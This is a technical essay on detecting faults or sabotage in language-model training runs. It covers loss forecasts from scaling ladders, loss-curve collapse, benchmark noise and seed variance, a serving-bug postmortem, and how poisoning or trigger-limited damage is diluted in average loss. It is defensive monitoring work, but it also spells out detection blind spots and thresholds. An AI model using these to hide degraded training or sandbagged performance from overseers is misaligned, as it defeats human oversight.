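No published figure gives the right loss for a new model, so the developer has to forecast it by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their final losses and extending the curve to the planned run. If the run's final loss is well above the forecast, the run may have a fault, even one that was active from the first step and left the training record looking normal.

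### Forecasting from a ladder of small runs

Engineers call such a series a scaling ladder. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model on the ladder gets the same number of training tokens per parameter, so compute alone determines the size of each run. The team then fits

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute, a sets the height of the curve, b is a negative exponent and c is the floor. This is the loss law reduced to one variable. The small runs also have to resemble the large one in their data. If fresh text will be scarce in the large run, small runs with plenty of it make the forecast too optimistic, so the Beam team builds the same scarcity into the smaller models.

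The curve also gives the compute needed to reach a given loss. To judge a proposed change to the recipe, the team calculates how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. A defender can use the same calculation to express any degradation in a suspect run as an equivalent loss of compute.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter example and its smaller relatives follow the refitted law exactly. A ladder of three models then gives these losses:

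| Compute (operations) | Final loss (nats) | Drop from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.5536 | |
| 10^21 | 2.3057 | 0.2479 |
| 10^22 | 2.1412 | 0.1645 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about two-thirds as much as the one before. If that pattern continues forever, the remaining drops add up to 0.324 nats, which puts the floor at 1.817. The planned run has 59 times the compute of the largest of the small models, and the curve predicts a loss of 1.974.

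Extending the curve magnifies small errors. Suppose the largest of the three models finishes 0.003 nats too high, perhaps because its learning rate was slightly off. The fitted floor rises to 1.843 and the forecast rises by 0.010 nats. A full-size run that wasted 29 percent of its compute would then match the forecast exactly. Real ladders usually have many more runs, which averages out part of this error but not an error that all the runs share.

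OpenAI made the method famous with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a curve of this form to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

### How far forecasts miss

To measure forecast errors, researchers fit a law to the smaller runs and use it to predict the largest ones. Videau and colleagues did this with runs from an earlier study, which they sorted into 14 groups by tokens per parameter. They held out the eight largest runs in each group, 112 in all. Their law, with the extra exponent k, predicted the final loss with an average error of 0.60 percent, compared with 2.34 percent for the standard law. The standard law's error was 3.47 percent for models near the best split between parameters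 and tokens. A separate one-variable curve for each group, like the Beam team's, had an average error of 0.99 percent over all the groups.

These forecasts required little extrapolation because the held-out runs came from the same grid as the fitted ones. On seven larger runs from the same study, with up to 25 billion parameters, the error was 2.31 percent for the law with k and 2.46 percent for the standard law.

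The longest public test for language models is Delphi, a ladder of training runs from the open-model project Marin. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, Delphi used 81 runs at seven compute budgets to fit the forecast and seven larger runs to check it. Marin registered the forecast in advance, according to its *About Delphi*. The largest run had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and the forecast was within 0.2 percent of its final loss, although the run used 300 times as much compute as the forecast did.

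However, one close result can be partly luck. *Meta Models* (2026) scored several forecasts on all seven large Delphi runs, using the average loss over a collection of test texts. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.0182 nats on average, or 0.6 to 0.9 percent if the loss is between 2 and 3 nats. The standard law missed by 0.149 nats. A method that corrects the standard law with a pretrained prediction model had the smallest average error, 0.0093 nats, but its error grew from 0.006 nats at 10^22 operations to 0.032 nats at 10^23.

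Forecasting may be easier in other fields. *Predict before you train* (2026) studies models of particle collisions and forecasts five runs with up to 113 times the compute used in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at worst.

### What an error of 0.6 percent hides

The next table converts three of the errors above into compute for the 70-billion-parameter example. The last column uses the version with k and the lower floor.

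| Forecast error | Where it occurred | Compute, standard law | Compute, law with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Largest Delphi run | 13% | 5% |
| 0.6% | Videau and colleagues, 112 runs | 34% | 15% |
| 2.3% | Videau and colleagues, seven larger runs | 76% | 46% |

If forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero, an average miss of 0.6 percent means a standard deviation of about 0.75 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a test then has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise in loss of 2.487 standard deviations, or 1.9 percent. In the example, that rise corresponds to losing about 70 percent of the compute under the standard law and about 40 percent under the law with k. Detecting a 10 percent loss of compute as reliably under the standard law would require a forecast with an average miss of about 0.05 percent.

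Differences between seeds contribute almost nothing to this threshold. An error of 0.6 percent is about 0.012 nats here, roughly 12 to 40 times the spread in Hu's better-trained groups of runs. Lowering the threshold requires a more accurate forecast, and more repeats of the production run would hardly help.

A forecast this accurate can still reveal a serious fault. SmolLM3's seeding bug is estimated to have raised the loss by roughly 0.05 nats, or about 2.4 percent, which is above the threshold. But if the small runs used for the forecast had the same bug, the forecast could also have been too high, which could have hidden the rise.

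A loss forecast that is too low makes a healthy run look damaged, and one that is too high hides damage. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a curve without a floor to the smaller Pythia models, and its forecast for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22 to 5.9 percent. A formula with five constants matched the smaller models even more closely, but its forecasts for the larger ones were worse, so a close fit to the smaller models is weak evidence of a good forecast.

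*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the scaling law repeatedly, each time to a separate set of 128 runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data and spread apart beyond it, mainly because each fit gave a different floor. The small models were also very sensitive to their settings. When the team tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models with poor settings tilt the curve, so a developer should tune them carefully even if it trains them only to make a forecast.

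Mlodozeniec and Frei limit this ambiguity with an algorithm that first finds the best fit, then searches for the highest loss that any fit almost as good would predict for the large run. If the run's actual loss is higher than that, the choice of constants can't easily explain it, although the formula itself could still be wrong.

A developer's own past forecast errors are a better basis for the threshold than anyone else's. The Beam team periodically combines many proposed changes and trains the next-largest model on its ladder. That model sets the new baseline only if its result agrees with the projection. Each check adds one forecast error to the record, and after enough of them the developer can estimate how often a healthy run would miss its forecast by more than the threshold.

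### Loss-curve collapse

A forecast of the final loss uses only one number from a run that may have had hundreds of thousands of steps. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to compare the whole curve. Let x be the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1, and let L(x) be the loss at that point. The normalized loss is

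ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀)/(L(1) − L₀)

where L₀ is the estimated floor. The numerator is the reducible loss at x and the denominator is the reducible loss at the end, so every normalized curve finishes at 1. In Qiu's experiments, models of different sizes traced nearly the same curve once normalized. This is loss-curve collapse.

The loss law explains why. With a constant learning rate, the loss partway through a run is roughly the final loss of a shorter run, so the data term at x is B/(xD)^β. At the best split between parameters and tokens, the data term at the end is α/β times the model-size term. Write r for α/β. When the reducible loss at x is divided by the reducible loss at the end, the model-size term cancels:

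ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1)

Neither N nor D appears in the result. With the example constants, ℓ is 1.14 at the halfway point. The 70-billion-parameter model's reducible loss falls from 0.179 nats at halfway to 0.157 at the end. With a hundredth of the compute, a model's reducible loss falls from 0.406 to 0.356, the same ratio. A falling learning rate changes the shape of the curve, but Qiu's theory and experiments indicate that the change is nearly the same at every size.

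Qiu and colleagues measure how tight the collapse is by dividing the standard deviation of ℓ(x) over all sizes and seeds by its average. They compare the result with the noise floor, here the relative spread in reducible loss between seeds at a single size. When the learning rate fell to zero, the normalized curves from different models differed by less than the noise floor for up to the last half of training.

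That is possible because the formula divides each run by its own final loss. Suppose an unlucky seed leaves a run's reducible loss 1 percent above average at 80 percent of training and 0.9 percent above average at the end. Dividing by the average final loss of all seeds would leave the full 1 percent. Dividing by the run's own final loss leaves 0.1 percent. In general, if ψ(x) is the relative deviation of a run from the average, then

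ℓ(x) ≈ average ℓ(x) × (1 + ψ(x) − ψ(1))

Only the noise added between x and the end remains. Late in training the learning rate is low, so each step adds little noise and the difference becomes very small.

The comparison can also reveal faults that don't show up in the final loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks of different widths with the same learning rate instead of adjusting it to the width, the curves no longer collapsed, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. But their transformers had only 10 million to 80 million parameters and learned to predict image data and chess moves, so the results don't show whether language models behave the same way.

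### When language models collapse

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras tested language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025). They found that the curves collapse if three things are the same at every model size.

The models need the same number of tokens per parameter. More tokens per parameter make the curve drop earlier and flatten for longer.

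They also need the same learning-rate schedule, measured in fractions of the run.

The optimizer's timescale has to match too. AdamW's weight decay makes the effect of old updates fade. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run over which an update still matters:

τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update fades over about 33,000 steps, so τ is 0.33 in a run of 100,000 steps. (B in this formula is not the constant in the loss law.)

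Many model families don't meet these conditions. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale, and their curves don't collapse. To use this comparison, a developer has to plan for it before training the family, or train a small model with matching settings. It may also be able to calculate a reference. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the curve's shape to models with 111 million parameters, and it closely matched a 3.3-billion-parameter run that used about 1,000 times as much compute.

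The phenomenon isn't limited to text. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, report that the curves of image generators also collapse.

### The Celerity incident

Bergsma and colleagues used the comparison while training Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. One run trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 234 tokens per parameter, or about 420 billion tokens. Its smoothed training loss rose suddenly, but only after more than 90 percent of the training was done. An engineer with only that curve would have looked for a cause in the last tenth of the run.

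The team compared the run with the normalized curve of the 500-million-parameter model from the same family. The two curves started to diverge at about 60 percent of training. About 126 billion tokens therefore passed between the start of the problem and the visible rise. The reference run used less than a tenth of the larger run's compute.

The team noticed from the date of the divergence that it coincided with a restart, when the job had moved to a new allocation of machines. The team therefore had no need to check whether the text near the end of the run was repetitive. It then ran tests with different batch sizes and measured how far each one departed from the reference.

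The cause was a numerical error in the loss kernel, the small program that computes the loss on the processor. The error occurred only at certain sizes of microbatch, the part of a batch that the hardware processes at one time. The team fixed the kernel and restarted from a point before the divergence, and the new run followed the reference closely.

Celerity also shows how a healthy run can depart from the reference. In the models with 20 tokens per parameter, the curves differed slightly at the start, which the team attributes to warm-up taking up different shares of the runs. In the larger models with 234 tokens per parameter, the training loss fell below the reference late in the run, while the held-out loss stayed in line with projections. Held-out loss is therefore the safer curve to compare. The incident was a single accidental fault, so it doesn't establish a false-alarm rate or the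 smallest fault the method would catch.

### The alignment blind spot

The formula for the normalized curve divides by the final loss, which nobody knows while the run is still going. Bergsma and colleagues considered two substitutes. One is a forecast from smaller models. The other, which they used for Celerity, is to choose the divisor that makes the run match the smallest model's curve as closely as possible between 25 and 50 percent of training. (They divide the total loss without subtracting a floor, because this gave the best alignment for their models.)

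The choice of divisor determines which faults the comparison can reveal. Suppose a healthy run has loss F × g(x), where g is the reference curve and F is the final loss. A fault that raises the loss by 1 percent throughout the run changes it to 1.01 × F × g(x). Choosing the divisor that gives the best match to g between 25 and 50 percent of the run then gives 1.01 × F. The normalized curve is still exactly g(x), so the comparison does not reveal the fault.

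If the same fault begins at 60 percent, it does not affect the stretch used for alignment, so the divisor is F. From 60 percent on, the run lies 1 percent above the reference. The table gives the gap for several starting points, assuming that the alignment matches the average over its stretch.

| Fault begins | Gap before the fault | Gap after the fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | none to measure | 0 |
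| At 10% of training | −1% | 0 |
| At 40% of training | −0.4% | +0.6% |
| At 60% of training | 0 | +1% |

In the second row, the run unexpectedly looks better than the reference at first and normal afterward, so an engineer who watches only for rising losses would miss the gap. Small early gaps also occur in healthy runs, as the warm-up differences in Celerity show.

Real damage is rarely exactly proportional. Suppose the model learns 10 percent less than it should from every step of the 70-billion-parameter run. Ignoring the learning-rate schedule, the loss law predicts a loss 0.21 percent too high in the middle of the alignment stretch and 0.15 percent too high at the end. Alignment removes the 0.21 percent, so the run appears to finish 0.06 percent below the reference, or about 0.0012 nats better than expected.

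The missing loss shows up in the divisor, which estimates the run's final loss and is 1 percent too high in the 1 percent case. A defender should therefore compare the divisor with the ladder's forecast, which is possible once half the training is done. This comparison is only as accurate as the forecast, so a fault present from the start is subject to the 0.6 percent test instead of the much finer test for a change in shape.

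Dividing by the forecast doesn't remove this limit. A fault present from the start appears as a constant gap, but so does an error in the forecast. If the forecast is 0.6 percent too low, a healthy run will sit 0.6 percent above it throughout. A defender can plot both versions. A change in the gap partway through suggests that something happened during the run, such as the restart in the Celerity incident.

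### Why benchmark forecasts are weaker

Developers also want to forecast benchmark scores, since buyers care more about correct answers than about loss. This is difficult because small models often get almost every hard question wrong. Their losses fall steadily with size, but their scores stay close to zero, so there is no trend in the scores to extend.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured the effect with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Delphi models stayed near the bottom of the scale up to 10^22 operations, and the largest model, with ten times as much compute, answered 25.9 percent correctly. An ordinary curve fitted to models with up to 10^20 operations gave a forecast 13 percentage points too low. Including models with up to 10^22 operations improved it by only one point. A fit to only the three smallest models was too high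 instead. For another model family and a harder test, a curve through the two smallest models predicted nearly 100 percent where the true score was 12.

To fix this, the team makes the test easier in steps, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models then score above zero, and the team fits one formula to both model size and the amount of help. They set the help to zero to get the forecast for the real test. Across several model families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

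Noise between seeds also affects forecast accuracy. A related method used on Delphi had an average error of 3.3 points when the team averaged three seeds at nearly every size, but 10.2 points with only the original seed. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to score. The Delphi models scored too low to fit the second step, so the project used models from outside the ladder. Lourie and colleagues point to evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data. So if a run matches its loss forecast but falls far short on benchmarks, a change in the data is one possible explanation. Even the better method had a median error of 4.3 points, so a shortfall of two or three points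 isn't enough to suggest that the data changed.

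## What evaluation suites can resolve

A benchmark score is the share of questions on a fixed list that a model answers correctly. A falling score is more direct evidence of a worse model than a rising loss is. But a model that gets 80 percent on one set of 1,000 questions could easily get 78 or 82 on another set of the same difficulty. Three sources of noise limit how small a drop a suite of benchmarks can reveal.

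### Questions, answers and seeds

A benchmark, like held-out text, is a finite sample, so any score depends partly on which questions it happens to include. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, a different hundred questions could reverse the order, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question.

A language model's answers also vary because it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. It can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The training seed is the third source of noise.

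Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the first two separately, using millions of answers to individual questions. Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Wang treats the training seed as another kind of prediction noise. It helps to keep seed noise separate from the variation between repeated answers, because retraining a model takes far more compute than querying it again.

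Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens, doesn't remove the noise from its score. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. At a low temperature, a model that would otherwise solve a problem on 60 percent of its attempts solves it almost every time, so the score depends less on chance in the attempts (prediction noise) and more on which problems were chosen (data noise).

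### Comparing two models

Suppose a trusted model and a suspect one each answer N questions, and both get a share p right. If the developer knows only the two total scores, the standard error of their difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/N)

For 1,000 questions at 80 percent accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 1.8 percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power, the minimum detectable drop is 2.487 standard errors, or 4.4 points.

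If both models answered the same questions, the developer can do better by comparing them question by question. Say that on 900 of the 1,000 questions the models are both right or both wrong. Those questions reveal nothing about which model is better, however hard or easy they are. On the other 100, exactly one model is right, and if the models are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. The lead of one model over the other then has a standard deviation of √100, or 10 questions, which is 1 point. In general, if the models disagree in correctness on a share q of the questions, the standard error is close to

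√(q/N)

and the minimum detectable drop in the example is 2.5 points. With 10,000 questions it is 0.8.

The developer can count the disagreements directly and doesn't need to guess q. Wang found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p) across many pairs of models with similar scores. At 80 percent accuracy, this means the two models disagree on 16 percent of the questions. Models trained with two versions of the same recipe may well disagree less.

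These figures leave out part of the seed noise. The paired test does allow for two runs of a recipe getting different questions right, since those questions count as disagreements. But some seeds make a model better or worse on many questions at once, which is the true difference in quality that Jordan separated from luck on the test set. If that true quality has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error for comparing one run with another becomes

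√(q/N + 2σ²)

The table uses a σ of half a point.

| Comparison at 80% accuracy | Detectable drop, 1,000 questions | Detectable drop, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Paired, 16% disagreement | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Paired, 10% disagreement | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Paired, 10% disagreement, with seed noise | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |

With seed noise included, even an unlimited supply of questions would leave a threshold of about 1.8 points. Only more training runs can lower it further. (A developer who uses the measured spread between seeds as σ will be slightly too cautious, because that spread also contains luck with the questions.)

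Asking every question several times reduces prediction noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang drew about 1,000 answers per problem and found that the standard error from prediction noise was around twice that from data noise. If the same ratio holds in the example, ten answers per question would lower the paired threshold from 2.5 points to 1.3, not counting seed noise. More answers per question could not lower it below 1.1. Asking ten thousand different questions once each would take the same number of answers and lower the threshold to 0.8, but someone would have to write the additional questions.

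Pairing and averaging work best together. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. For a typical pair of models, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference on it at 12 points with neither technique, 8 points with one, and 2 to 4 points with both. A true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time, so the minimum detectable difference is larger.

A suite also gives more chances for a false alarm. If a suite has ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, keeping its overall false-alarm rate at about 5 percent requires a rate of 0.5 percent on each benchmark, which raises each benchmark's paired threshold from 2.5 to 3.4 points. The suite average has a threshold of 0.8 points, but a 5-point drop on one benchmark lowers that average by only 0.5 points. The developer therefore needs to test the average for general damage and each benchmark for damage to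 a single skill.

### Measured differences between training runs

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic measurement of how much benchmark scores vary between training runs. A team at Meta trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the initial weights. The table shows some of their results. The last column converts their 95 percent margins of error for one model's score into standard errors.

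| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error from the choice of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
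| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |

On most of these benchmarks, the spread between seeds is about half the usual error bar. A developer with several healthy runs can compare a suspect model's scores with theirs on the same questions, and use the spread between seeds instead of the error bar to set the threshold for detecting a difference.

Some of the scores were too low to reveal damage. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, the models still scored no better than guessing after 210 billion tokens, so damage could not lower their scores further. When Madaan's team scored the full text of each option instead of its letter, the same models reached 37.5 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. The letter format becomes useful later in training, and in a 13-billion-parameter model, its score jumped at about 800 billion tokens.

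Later work offers a way to estimate the noise with less compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed in their initial weights and ten in their data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run. That fluctuation accounted for 82 percent of the variation across benchmarks in initialization noise and 86 percent in data-order noise. On ARC-Challenge, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run covered a range of 1.7 points. A developer can therefore learn from one run which benchmarks are noisy. But all the checkpoints share the run's seed and any fault present from the start, so their scores may be close together and still all be too low.

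HellaSwag scores fluctuate little but separate models trained on different data poorly, while ARC-Challenge scores are noisy but separate them well. Heineman and colleagues found that the ratio of separation to noise predicted whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither property alone did. By the same logic, a defender should choose benchmarks whose scores change a lot under a known degradation, relative to their noise.

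Averaging scores over a suite cancels much of the noise. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) saved a 1.6-billion-parameter model after 90 percent of its training and finished the run three times, on different text each time. The ten-task averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although single tasks varied by up to 0.9. Fully separate runs would probably differ more, because these three shared the first 90 percent of their training.

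In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens three times, with seeds that changed both the initial weights and the data order. Averaging their ten benchmarks by category gives 54.4, 54.0 and 54.5 percent for the three runs, a range of about half a point and a standard deviation of about 0.3. Each score was an average over six checkpoints, so single checkpoints would vary more.

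When one run is compared with another, standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 points give minimum detectable drops of about 0.35 and 1 point. As with loss, three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, so the true thresholds could be much higher.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also show that results from a single checkpoint can mislead. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. In one 500-million-parameter model, a change to the recipe seemed to raise the BLiMP score by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but it lowered the average score over six checkpoints by 0.3 points.

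### Fine-tuning and coding agents

Fine-tuning can be far noisier than pretraining. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught open models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks improving the training data before they repeated one configuration with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The team gives the usual error bar for that many questions as 3.4 points either way, but this covers only variation from the choice of questions. Every effect of data or recipe the team had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between seeds.

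With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, comparing one run with another would reliably reveal only a drop of about 15 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. (They require 90 percent power and test for changes in both directions. The test used here would need about 6 and 23.)

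The scores also don't look like a bell curve. Two runs scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower, which could easily pass for sabotage. The low run did much worse on logic questions, and it left out the requested answer line in 41 percent of its answers, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others. A developer who records formatting failures separately can at least see where such a drop comes from. Other behavior hardly depended on the seed. All three runs reasoned in Greek almost without exception, so a run that didn't would have stood out.

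For agents, which work through a task in many steps, the main problem is the small number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and Terminal-Bench, another agent test, has fewer than 100, according to Wang. If agents solve half the tasks and make one attempt at each, the smallest detectable drop under Wang's rule for a typical pair is 5.6 points with 500 tasks and more than 12 with fewer than 100. The bell-curve formulas are also less reliable for such small tests.

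Repeated attempts at each task make small differences much easier to detect. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that on SWE-bench Verified, data noise was only about a sixth as large as prediction noise. With one attempt per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. With 36 attempts per task, the threshold of 5.6 points would fall to about 1.3, but this would require 18,000 attempts per model. These calculations leave out variation between training seeds, so the real thresholds are higher.

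### When benchmarks see more than the loss

Loss is a more sensitive measure of wasted compute than benchmark scores are. Gao and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and again on 240 billion. With the smaller amount, which is like losing a third of the tokens, the ten-task average was 1.0 point lower and the loss was about 0.02 nats higher, judging by the perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The 1.0-point drop is three to ten times the seed noise in the two suites above, while 0.02 nats is more than twenty times the seed noise in Hu's models. Similarly, the NVFP4 run's loss was visibly too high, but its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed.

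Benchmarks are more useful than loss when nobody knows what the loss should be, as with SmolLM3's seeding bug, or when a change affects the loss and the model's abilities differently. Gao's team tested a recipe that puts each document's web address before its text. Judged by loss alone, the resulting model was slightly worse than the standard one, with a perplexity of 13.3 instead of 13.2, but it scored as well on benchmarks as the model trained on 240 billion tokens.

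The same recipe needs a final stage of training on text without addresses. When the team left that stage out, the model did badly on ordinary questions, averaging 50.3 percent across ten tasks instead of 56.7. The effect varied widely by task. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 37.2 percent, while PIQA, which asks about practical physical tasks, lost only 0.5 points. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 2.5. A held-out loss measured on text with addresses wouldn't test the model on text without them, which is where it fails.

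### Why probabilities reveal smaller changes

Accuracy records only whether a model's top answer is right, so it discards most of the information in the model's answer probabilities. If the probability of the right answer falls from 90 to 70 percent, that answer still ranks first and the score doesn't change. A small degradation can change the score only on questions where the right answer and a wrong one are almost equally likely.

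For a multiple-choice question, let the margin be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. The model is right when the margin is positive. Suppose the margins over 1,000 questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and 80 percent of them are positive. Each tenth of a nat near zero then contains about 1.4 percent of the questions, so a degradation that lowers every margin by 0.05 nats lowers accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. Suppose also that retraining the model changes the margin on a typical question by about half a nat in either direction, ten times as much as the degradation does.

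The retrained model and the original differ in correctness on about 5.6 percent of the questions, so the paired test on accuracy can detect a drop as small as 1.9 points, which corresponds to a fall of 0.13 nats in the margin. The average margin has a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or 0.016 nats, so a test on it can detect a fall as small as 0.04 nats. In this example, switching from accuracy to margins improves sensitivity as much as using eleven times as many questions. Seed noise that shifts all the margins together limits both tests.

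The measurements mostly suggest that scores based on the probabilities of the answers detect small changes better than accuracy does. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across Madaan and colleagues' ten models was 2.2 percent of the average for accuracy and 0.3 percent for a probability score. The smaller spread alone doesn't prove greater sensitivity, because a degradation might also move the probability score less. A better sign is how steadily the scores improved over training, which Madaan and colleagues measured on a scale where 1 means that every checkpoint beat the one before. Of the ten tests with both kinds of score, the probability score was steadier on seven, including COPA (0.90 versus 0.56) and HumanEval (0.98 versus 0.79).

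On GSM8K, however, the figure fell from 0.74 to 0.30, possibly because a mathematics problem has many correct written solutions and the score measures the probability of only one. Heineman and colleagues also recommend replacing accuracy with a measure such as perplexity when that measure has a better signal-to-noise ratio. A defender should still keep the accuracy score, because a model can assign lower probability to correct answers without losing any ability that users would notice.

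### A partial fault that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened some of its Claude models' answers in August and September of that year. The bugs arose in serving, the process of running finished models for users, rather than in training. But the case shows how routine evaluations can miss a fault that affects only some answers.

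The first bug began on August 5 and sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made some servers drop the most likely next token. It came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

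Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its usual checks include benchmarks and trial releases to small groups, and it admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It also says that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted step doesn't always produce a wrong final answer.

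Anthropic doesn't report how much accuracy the affected requests lost, but if it was 20 points and 0.8 percent of requests were affected, the average benchmark score would fall by only 0.16 points. At 10 percent disagreement, a paired test would need about 240,000 questions to detect that. With 16 percent affected, the average would fall by 3.2 points, which a 1,000-question test would probably detect, but only if its requests passed through the faulty servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

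It also added tests for unexpected characters, which can work with far fewer answers. A healthy model almost never writes Thai in reply to an English question, so there is hardly any noise. If a fault caused this in 0.3 percent of answers, a sample of 1,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. The same fault would lower a benchmark score by at most 0.3 points.

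## Damage confined to one topic or trigger

The average loss, like an average benchmark score, hardly changes when a fault affects only a small part of the text.

### The dilution rule

Suppose a held-out set has N tokens and a fault makes the model worse on a share f of them. The average loss is the sum of all the token losses divided by N. If the affected tokens become worse by δ nats on average and the others stay the same, the sum rises by f × N × δ. Dividing by N gives

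change in average loss = f × δ

If a subject supplies 1 token in 10,000 and the loss on each of those tokens rises by 0.5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005 nats. The damage within that subject is still serious, since a correct token that used to get a probability of 13.5 percent now gets 8.2 percent. The least noisy group of full runs described earlier had a standard deviation of 0.0003 nats, six times the rise in average loss. At that noise level, a developer would need about 450 runs with the fault and 450 without it to detect the difference. If a trigger never occurs in the held-out text, f is zero and the average doesn't change.

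The rule assumes that the fault does not change the loss on other text. If it raises that loss by u, the average loss rises by a further (1 − f) × u. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this side effect by training matched models with and without corrupted text. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law in the share of corrupted text.

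A simple argument gives an exponent of 2. The loss is nearly flat around the best weights, so if the weights shift in proportion to the corrupted share, the loss rises in proportion to the square of that share. Cutting the share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would then reduce the side effect 10,000-fold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so the real side effect may shrink more slowly. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares than studies of hidden triggers do, so extending their curve down to a few hundred documents is risky.

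### Splitting the loss by domain

A developer can undo the dilution by measuring the loss separately for each domain, meaning each subject or source of text. Let s be the standard deviation, from token to token, of the difference between two models' losses, and let d be the rise worth detecting. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power, the number of tokens needed is

6.2 × (s/d)²

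With the 0.5 nats assumed for s earlier, finding the damage in the overall average would take 620 million held-out tokens, even if seeds made no difference. Within the affected domain, the formula gives six. (A bell-curve formula is unreliable for so few tokens, and a few dozen separate passages would be a sensible minimum.)

| Rise in the domain's loss | Tokens needed, one domain watched | Tokens needed per domain, 546 domains watched |
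|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 6 | 21 |
| 0.1 nats | 155 | 525 |
| 0.01 nats | 15,500 | 52,500 |
| 0.001 nats | 1.5 million | 5.3 million |

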